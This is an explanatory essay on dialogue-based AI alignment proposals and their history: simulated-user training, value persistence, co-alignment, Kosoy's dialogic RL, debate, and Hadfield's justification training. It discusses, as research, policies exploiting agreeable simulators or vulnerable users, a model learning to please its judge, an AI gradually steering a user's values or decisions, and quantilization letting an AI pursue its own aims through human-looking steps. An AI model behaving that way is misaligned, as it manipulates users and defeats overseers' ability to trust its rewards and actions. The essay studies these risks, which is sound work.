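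Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on the damage. Let δᵢ be the difference between the simulator and a real user at turn i, found by adding up the differences in probability over all possible replies. For a conversation of H turns in which the reward at each turn is at most R_max,

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ, summed from i = 0 to H − 1

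where J is the policy's expected total reward with real or simulated users. Early errors count for more because they affect every later turn. If δ is always 0.01, the possible error is 0.55 R_max over 10 turns and 2.1 R_max over 20, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it. If the reward comes only at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the same reasoning gives an error that grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

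The most common fault they describe is an overly agreeable simulator, which accepts wrong answers or gives away the right one, and the policy learns to exploit this. They therefore fine-tuned a simulator on examples of how users reply and compared it with one that was only given instructions. The model being trained was Gemma-3-4B. BLEU measures how closely the edited document matches the target text.

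| Training | Maths conversations, accuracy | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Recorded conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Simulator with instructions only | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In document editing, training with the simulator that had not been fine-tuned was worse than no training. In the maths task, the difference between the two simulators' results was within the usual variation between runs. Wang and colleagues present the fine-tuned simulator as grounded in human behaviour, but they fine-tuned it on conversations in which a larger model played the user. The experiment shows that a bad simulator can make training counterproductive, but it doesn't show that the better simulator resembles people.

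Real human messages are a better source. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained models to write the next line of everyday conversations. Models trained using a language model's scores for similarity to the real line earned higher scores, but their lines became wordy and overeager, and annotators never preferred them to the real ones. Models trained directly to predict the real lines won 47% to 50% of comparisons, where 50% would mean annotators had no overall preference. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) applies the same idea to conversations between people and chatbots. Its simulator also learns when users leave, which is useful because users often leave once they have what they came for.

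A model can also carry habits it learned with simulated users into other conversations. Some of the training tasks in *Beam Model Technical Report* used simulated customers who held back information, so the model had to ask for it. Afterwards the model asked needless questions in ordinary conversations too, so the developers added the penalties for padding and withholding.

A perfect simulator of users would remove the errors that come from simulation, but not the problem that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of real users reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst urges, an accurate simulation will include such users, and a chatbot trained on it can learn to exploit them. To prevent this, developers need a way to identify undeserved good ratings that doesn't rely on the user's reaction.

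### Whose values last through a conversation

Users also influence the AI. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the two sides favour different but legitimate values, such as independence and security. They steered three models, acting as assistants, towards one value and had another model play a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one. After each of ten turns, a classifier estimated from the assistant's internal activity which value it was expressing more strongly.

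Without any steering, all three models favoured independence over security and concern for others over personal power. When the user and the steering pushed towards opposite values, the value the model already favoured had the higher average score in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the user or the steering supported that value. The count somewhat overstates this tendency, because the favoured value started with a higher score.

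Early success in steering models often faded. In one set of conversations, Qwen3-14B had instructions to stress independence while the user pushed for security. Its score for independence relative to security was 2.1 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Changing the model's internal activity directly had a longer-lasting effect than instructions, but the model sometimes began repeating itself. All the users were simulated, and nobody checked the classifier against human judgment. Even so, developers who add the results of an alignment dialogue to a model's instructions have good reason to test more than its first answer.

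Li and Song (2025) argue in *Co-Alignment* that people and AI systems should both adapt. They say that current methods treat human thinking as fixed, and that people and AI systems do better when both change, as chess players do when they learn from their computers. Their measures of success therefore include how well a human and an AI learn to predict each other and how compatible their ways of representing a task become.

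In the main experiment, an AI that sees only the squares around it has to cross a grid full of obstacles, guided by short signals from a partner who sees the whole map. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both could adapt and 70.3% when only the AI could. The comparison is hard to interpret because the lower-scoring version also lacked several other components, including a network that gave the partner advice. The partner was itself a neural network, so the experiment doesn't show how people would change or whether they would want to.

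Adaptation is harmless in this game because the goal is fixed and the partner changes only how it communicates. People who learn to phrase their requests more clearly adapt in much the same way. But a score for mutual adaptation would also go up if the user with the full phone gradually came to share the assistant's indifference to old pictures. Whether that is a loss depends on what the user cared about beforehand, which the score doesn't measure.

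Li and Song do limit how far the human may change. Their training objective includes the penalty

λ_H · max(0, D_KL(π_H ‖ π_H⁰) − τ_H)

where π_H⁰ is the human's original policy, π_H is the new one, D_KL measures the difference between them, and τ_H is the amount of change that goes unpenalized. This restricts the amount of change but not its content. Suppose a user faces 1,000 equally common kinds of decision, and the AI changes only one of them, by raising the chance that they delete their family pictures from 1% to 99%. The difference for that decision is about 4.5, but averaged over all 1,000 it is 0.0045. In one of their tests, Li and Song deliberately disturb the communication between the partners by about 0.02, more than four times as much. A useful limit would have to give more weight to the decisions that matter most to the user, so the AI would first have to find out which ones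 those are.

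## How the proposals were presented to safety researchers

Kosoy set out dialogic RL in comments on her own forum page, where anyone could reply. In the first comment, she called it a preliminary description and credited a Tumblr user with the name. Later comments added the dangerousness bound and the new definition of regret for users who change their minds. She posted the first comment before presenting the proposal in a talk in August 2020.

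### The talk of August 2020

The talk was part of an online event on Monday 17 August and is listed on the organisers' page, AI Safety Discussion Days, as "Dialogic Reinforcement Learning: learning preferences by asking questions". In the abstract, Kosoy describes a draft proposal for an "end-to-end solution of the AI alignment problem". She promises to compare it with some approaches from "prosaic alignment", weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each, and suggest further research. Prosaic alignment is work based on the expectation that advanced AI will come from machine learning much like today's, and it includes debate and learning from human feedback.

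"End-to-end" is a large claim. Debate gives developers a way to judge an AI's answers, whereas dialogic RL is also supposed to cover how the AI learns what its user values and how it then acts safely in the world. The word "draft" was accurate, because Kosoy had a design for each of these parts but no theorem about the whole.

The abstract doesn't give the result of the comparison. Kosoy later told forum readers that a recording of the talk exists. In writing, she has compared dialogic RL with iterated amplification, a prosaic proposal that relies on forecasting what a person would write after long thought. She considers iterated amplification vulnerable to attacks from the future.

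The Discussion Days began in June 2020. They were mainly for people who worked on preventing catastrophic or existential risks from AI, or planned to soon, but others could join. The August event lasted five hours and had two talks. One presented a formal scheme for an AI that nobody knew how to build. In the other, John Maxwell discussed the safety of "GPT-N", meaning future successors of OpenAI's language models.

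The organisers kept changing the format, but they described it as giving a speaker everyone's attention for about an hour and a half. They recommended talking for 30 to 45 minutes, which left at least half the time for questions. They advised speakers to choose something they wanted feedback on, to skip whatever people could easily read elsewhere, and not to worry if some listeners got lost. Participants spent the rest of the event in one-on-one conversations and in groups of three to five, on topics they had proposed and voted for.

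*Online AI Safety Discussion Day*, the announcement for an event that October, schedules 90 minutes for the welcome, the talk and a break, then an hour of paired conversations and an hour of group discussion. A speaker who followed the advice would have spoken for at most about a fifth of the three and a half hours. This is a good format for an unfinished proposal, but it leaves little to read afterwards because most of the criticism happens in private conversations.

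Five weeks after Kosoy's talk, Koen Holtman argued at another Discussion Day that researchers can make plenty of progress on off switches and corrigibility without abandoning mainstream models of machine intelligence. Holtman's abstract doesn't mention Kosoy, but Kosoy's programme takes the other approach, starting by building a new theory of learning.

### Debate at Web-TAISU

Three months earlier, many of the same subjects had come up at Web-TAISU, an online "unconference" whose participants decided the programme. Linsefors (2020) explains in *Web-TAISU* that the event was planned for a residential centre in Blackpool but moved online because of the pandemic. In the opening call, each person could propose a session. Anyone interested waved, and the proposer decided whether to go ahead. Linsefors especially recommended sessions on ideas that people didn't yet understand well enough to put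 in a blog post.

Kosoy gave a two-part talk there on "quasi-Bayesianism", an early name for infra-Bayesianism, so this community could hear about the mathematical foundations before Kosoy presented the alignment scheme that draws on them.

Joe Collman's talk at the same event covered debate and factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into pieces small enough for people to answer separately. Collman had been working on debate with OpenAI, largely with Beth Barnes, and recommended that listeners first read OpenAI's 2019 writing about it. The talk's title also included the phrase "outstanding issues". A speaker on debate could start from a published method and concentrate on its problems, while Kosoy also had to explain the proposed method.

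The format seems to have appealed to people. In June, *Web AI discussion Groups* (Hobson, 2020) announced a similar event "after the success of Web Taisu". Participants would post topics and vote on them through Reddit.

### Laboratory papers and the talks that followed them

Some of this audience had already heard about debate elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers published their paper on the method in 2018, and that year Amanda Askell explained it at EA Global in London, a conference for the effective altruism movement. Her talk was about how social scientists could help align AI, which is relevant to debate because the method depends on how well human judges reason.

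DeepMind presented Sparrow in a paper and a blog post. Rory Greig, a member of the team, later spoke to AI Safety Hub Edinburgh. According to the Bayes Centre's announcement, *Building Safer Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, he would discuss how to use human judgement to prevent failures such as biased or toxic answers, and whether the dialogue setting could play an important role.

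By then, Greig's team had a working chatbot and could report how often raters had made it break a rule. Kosoy, whom Petillo describes as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, could present only the reasoning behind the design. People at Greig's talk could therefore ask whether the raters had tried hard enough, while those at Kosoy's could ask only whether the design's assumptions were plausible and its parts fitted together.

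### Hadfield's talk on justification

Gillian Hadfield, an economist by training who taught law for decades, presented a different idea of dialogue at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. The abstract, *Alignment is social*, lists three projects: building agents that can work out a community's norms, training models through reinforcement learning to justify their behaviour in ways that do well in social debate, and setting up human juries to oversee what models do.

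In *Alignment is social*, a repeat of the talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI, Hadfield (2025) objects to the idea behind most current methods, that developers extract people's preferences and put them into a model. Hadfield argues that human groups hold together because their members share judgments about what is acceptable. Those judgments come from institutions, a term Hadfield uses broadly enough to include both courts and an argument at work about who left the milk out.

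Reasoning about what is acceptable is therefore "fundamentally social and dialogic". Someone who didn't collect berries has to give the others a reason, which they can reject. Communities also have rules about what counts as a good reason. For example, a lawyer can't argue the opposite of last week's position without explaining why.

Hadfield's group plans to collect examples of better and worse reasoning by such rules and train models on them. The approach follows the reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek used on questions with checkable answers. The main weakness of the comparison is that justifications, unlike maths problems, have no answer key. Somebody has to judge them, and a model may learn to please that judge. This happened in the debate experiment on competition mathematics when a model had no critic to oppose it.

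Hadfield's own account of human reasoning suggests the same problem. Drawing on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, Hadfield says that people's first reasons are usually poor and self-serving, since they usually go unchallenged, and that they improve when other people criticize them. If this also holds for models, the training would need a challenger as well as a judge, making it a form of debate about conduct instead of facts.

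It would also address a different kind of value than the other proposals do. An assistant with a good sense of social norms might hesitate to delete photos that other people had sent. But no norm covers one user's plan to make an album for a sister, so the assistant could justify deleting the holiday pictures to everyone except the user.

At ICML, Hadfield spoke in a huge ballroom where the lights kept her from seeing the audience. The FAR.AI session was small enough for people to interrupt and had about 19 minutes for questions. The published transcript includes the objections.

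One person asked whether developers could use human feedback to learn each individual's understanding of the shared norms. Hadfield agreed that individuals have such an understanding but said that it goes out of date, as when norms about masks changed quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agent therefore has to keep observing the community after training ends.

Another questioner was "pretty worried about this proposal in general". Institutions now have to act through people, who can resist when an institution goes too far. If AI agents took over that work, institutions could drift away from what people want, or give more power to whoever controls the agents. Hadfield replied that an AI can follow human institutions without taking part in them, and that whether AIs should sit on juries or vote is a separate decision. This answers only part of the objection, since an agent that follows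 an institution's orders could still replace people who might have refused. Hadfield accepted that giving corporations legal rights had let them influence the institutions meant to control them, and thought that agents running businesses might eventually want some representation too.

### Which proposal came first

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was "the first proposal for approaching the AI alignment problem via a dialogue". The claim as worded is wrong, because more than two years earlier Kosoy had given a public talk about solving the alignment problem with an AI that learns its user's preferences by asking questions.

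The mistake is easy to understand. A forum comment has no title or abstract that a literature search would find, and the abstract of Kosoy's talk is on an events page among a dozen others. A narrower claim would also have been reasonable, because the answer depends on what counts as approaching alignment through dialogue:

| What counts | Earliest of these proposals |
|---|---|
| People use an exchange of arguments to check an AI | Debate, 2018 |
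| An AI questions its user about their values and beliefs | Dialogic RL, by August 2020 |
| A user and an AI discuss, entirely in ordinary language, why its help no longer fits | Alignment dialogues, 2023 |

The second and third proposals are similar, despite their different styles. In both, the user can ask questions as well as answer them, and the AI builds an explicit model of what the user wants. Kosoy adds the formal language and the defences against manipulation, while Chen and colleagues add the idea that alignment breaks down over time and needs repair.

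In their survey of related work, Chen and colleagues mention neither dialogic RL nor debate. They begin with Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should learn human values from behaviour, followed by Patrick Butlin's objection that people's values differ and that people often act irrationally. They also cite Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning an AI with someone's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. They draw on research into how teams develop a shared understanding of their task, and into "dialogue alignment", the way two speakers gradually adopt the same words and even the same posture. Because that term resembles "AI alignment", researchers in either field have more difficulty searching for work in the other.

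Kosoy mostly cites work from the safety community, including quantilization and the debate paper. Hadfield draws on anthropology, law and cognitive science, but also cites a 2014 paper on value learning by Nate Soares of MIRI. Hadfield has written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the assistance game paper, about "silly rules", arbitrary norms that help keep a group's system of norms working.

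The assistance game is the closest thing the proposals have to a shared reference point. Russell is one of its authors, Hadfield works with another, and Kosoy argues that the dangerousness bound improves on it. Chen and colleagues define their approach partly by contrast with Russell's reliance on behaviour, although the human in an assistance game can teach the robot deliberately.

### Criticism, user studies and replication

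Readers could criticize proposals fastest on forums. One reader of Kosoy's page questioned the number of parts in the design, and she replied there. Another objected to the imaginary Nirvana state. Kosoy raised the conflict between debate and the dangerousness bound while answering a reader's comment about something else. An author who had to wait for a finished paper might not have mentioned that problem until it was solved.

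The discussion of Kosoy's wider programme shows how the process can correct a misunderstanding. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes says he has low confidence and had trouble understanding parts of Kosoy's view. A reader argued in the comments that quantilization is safe while it amounts to slightly lucky imitation of a human, but not when the AI repeats it many times. If an AI picks from the best hundredth of a person's likely actions at each of ten steps, it can make some sequences up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as the person would. The result could be an AI that pursues its own aims through human-looking steps. The reader added that Kosoy had pointed out a way around this in the timeline-driven scheme, where the human's forecasts score the options.

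This kind of exchange depends on readers who can follow the mathematics, which even Byrnes found difficult. It also can't show how ordinary users would react. Chen and colleagues' focus groups showed that users may dislike questions about their values, which is a practical problem for dialogic RL too. But their participants judged scripted conversations, so the study couldn't test whether an AI would learn to ask questions that produce convenient answers, a danger that much of Kosoy's design addresses.

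Reviewers are supposed to check academic papers before publication, but this clearly doesn't guarantee that a claim to be first is right. Authors also revise their claims between versions, as happened with IRDA's result for self-driving cars.

Machine learning papers described methods that other researchers could run. The team that developed REVOIR, for example, could test another group's method, STaR-GATE, in its simulated kitchen. Debate benefited even more because the 2018 paper defined a game with turns, a judge and a winner. Other teams could try it with human judges, weaker models and trained critics, and theorists could find a flaw and change the rules. To test dialogic RL in the same way, somebody would first have to choose a formal language, write the annotations and decide which questions people can trust.
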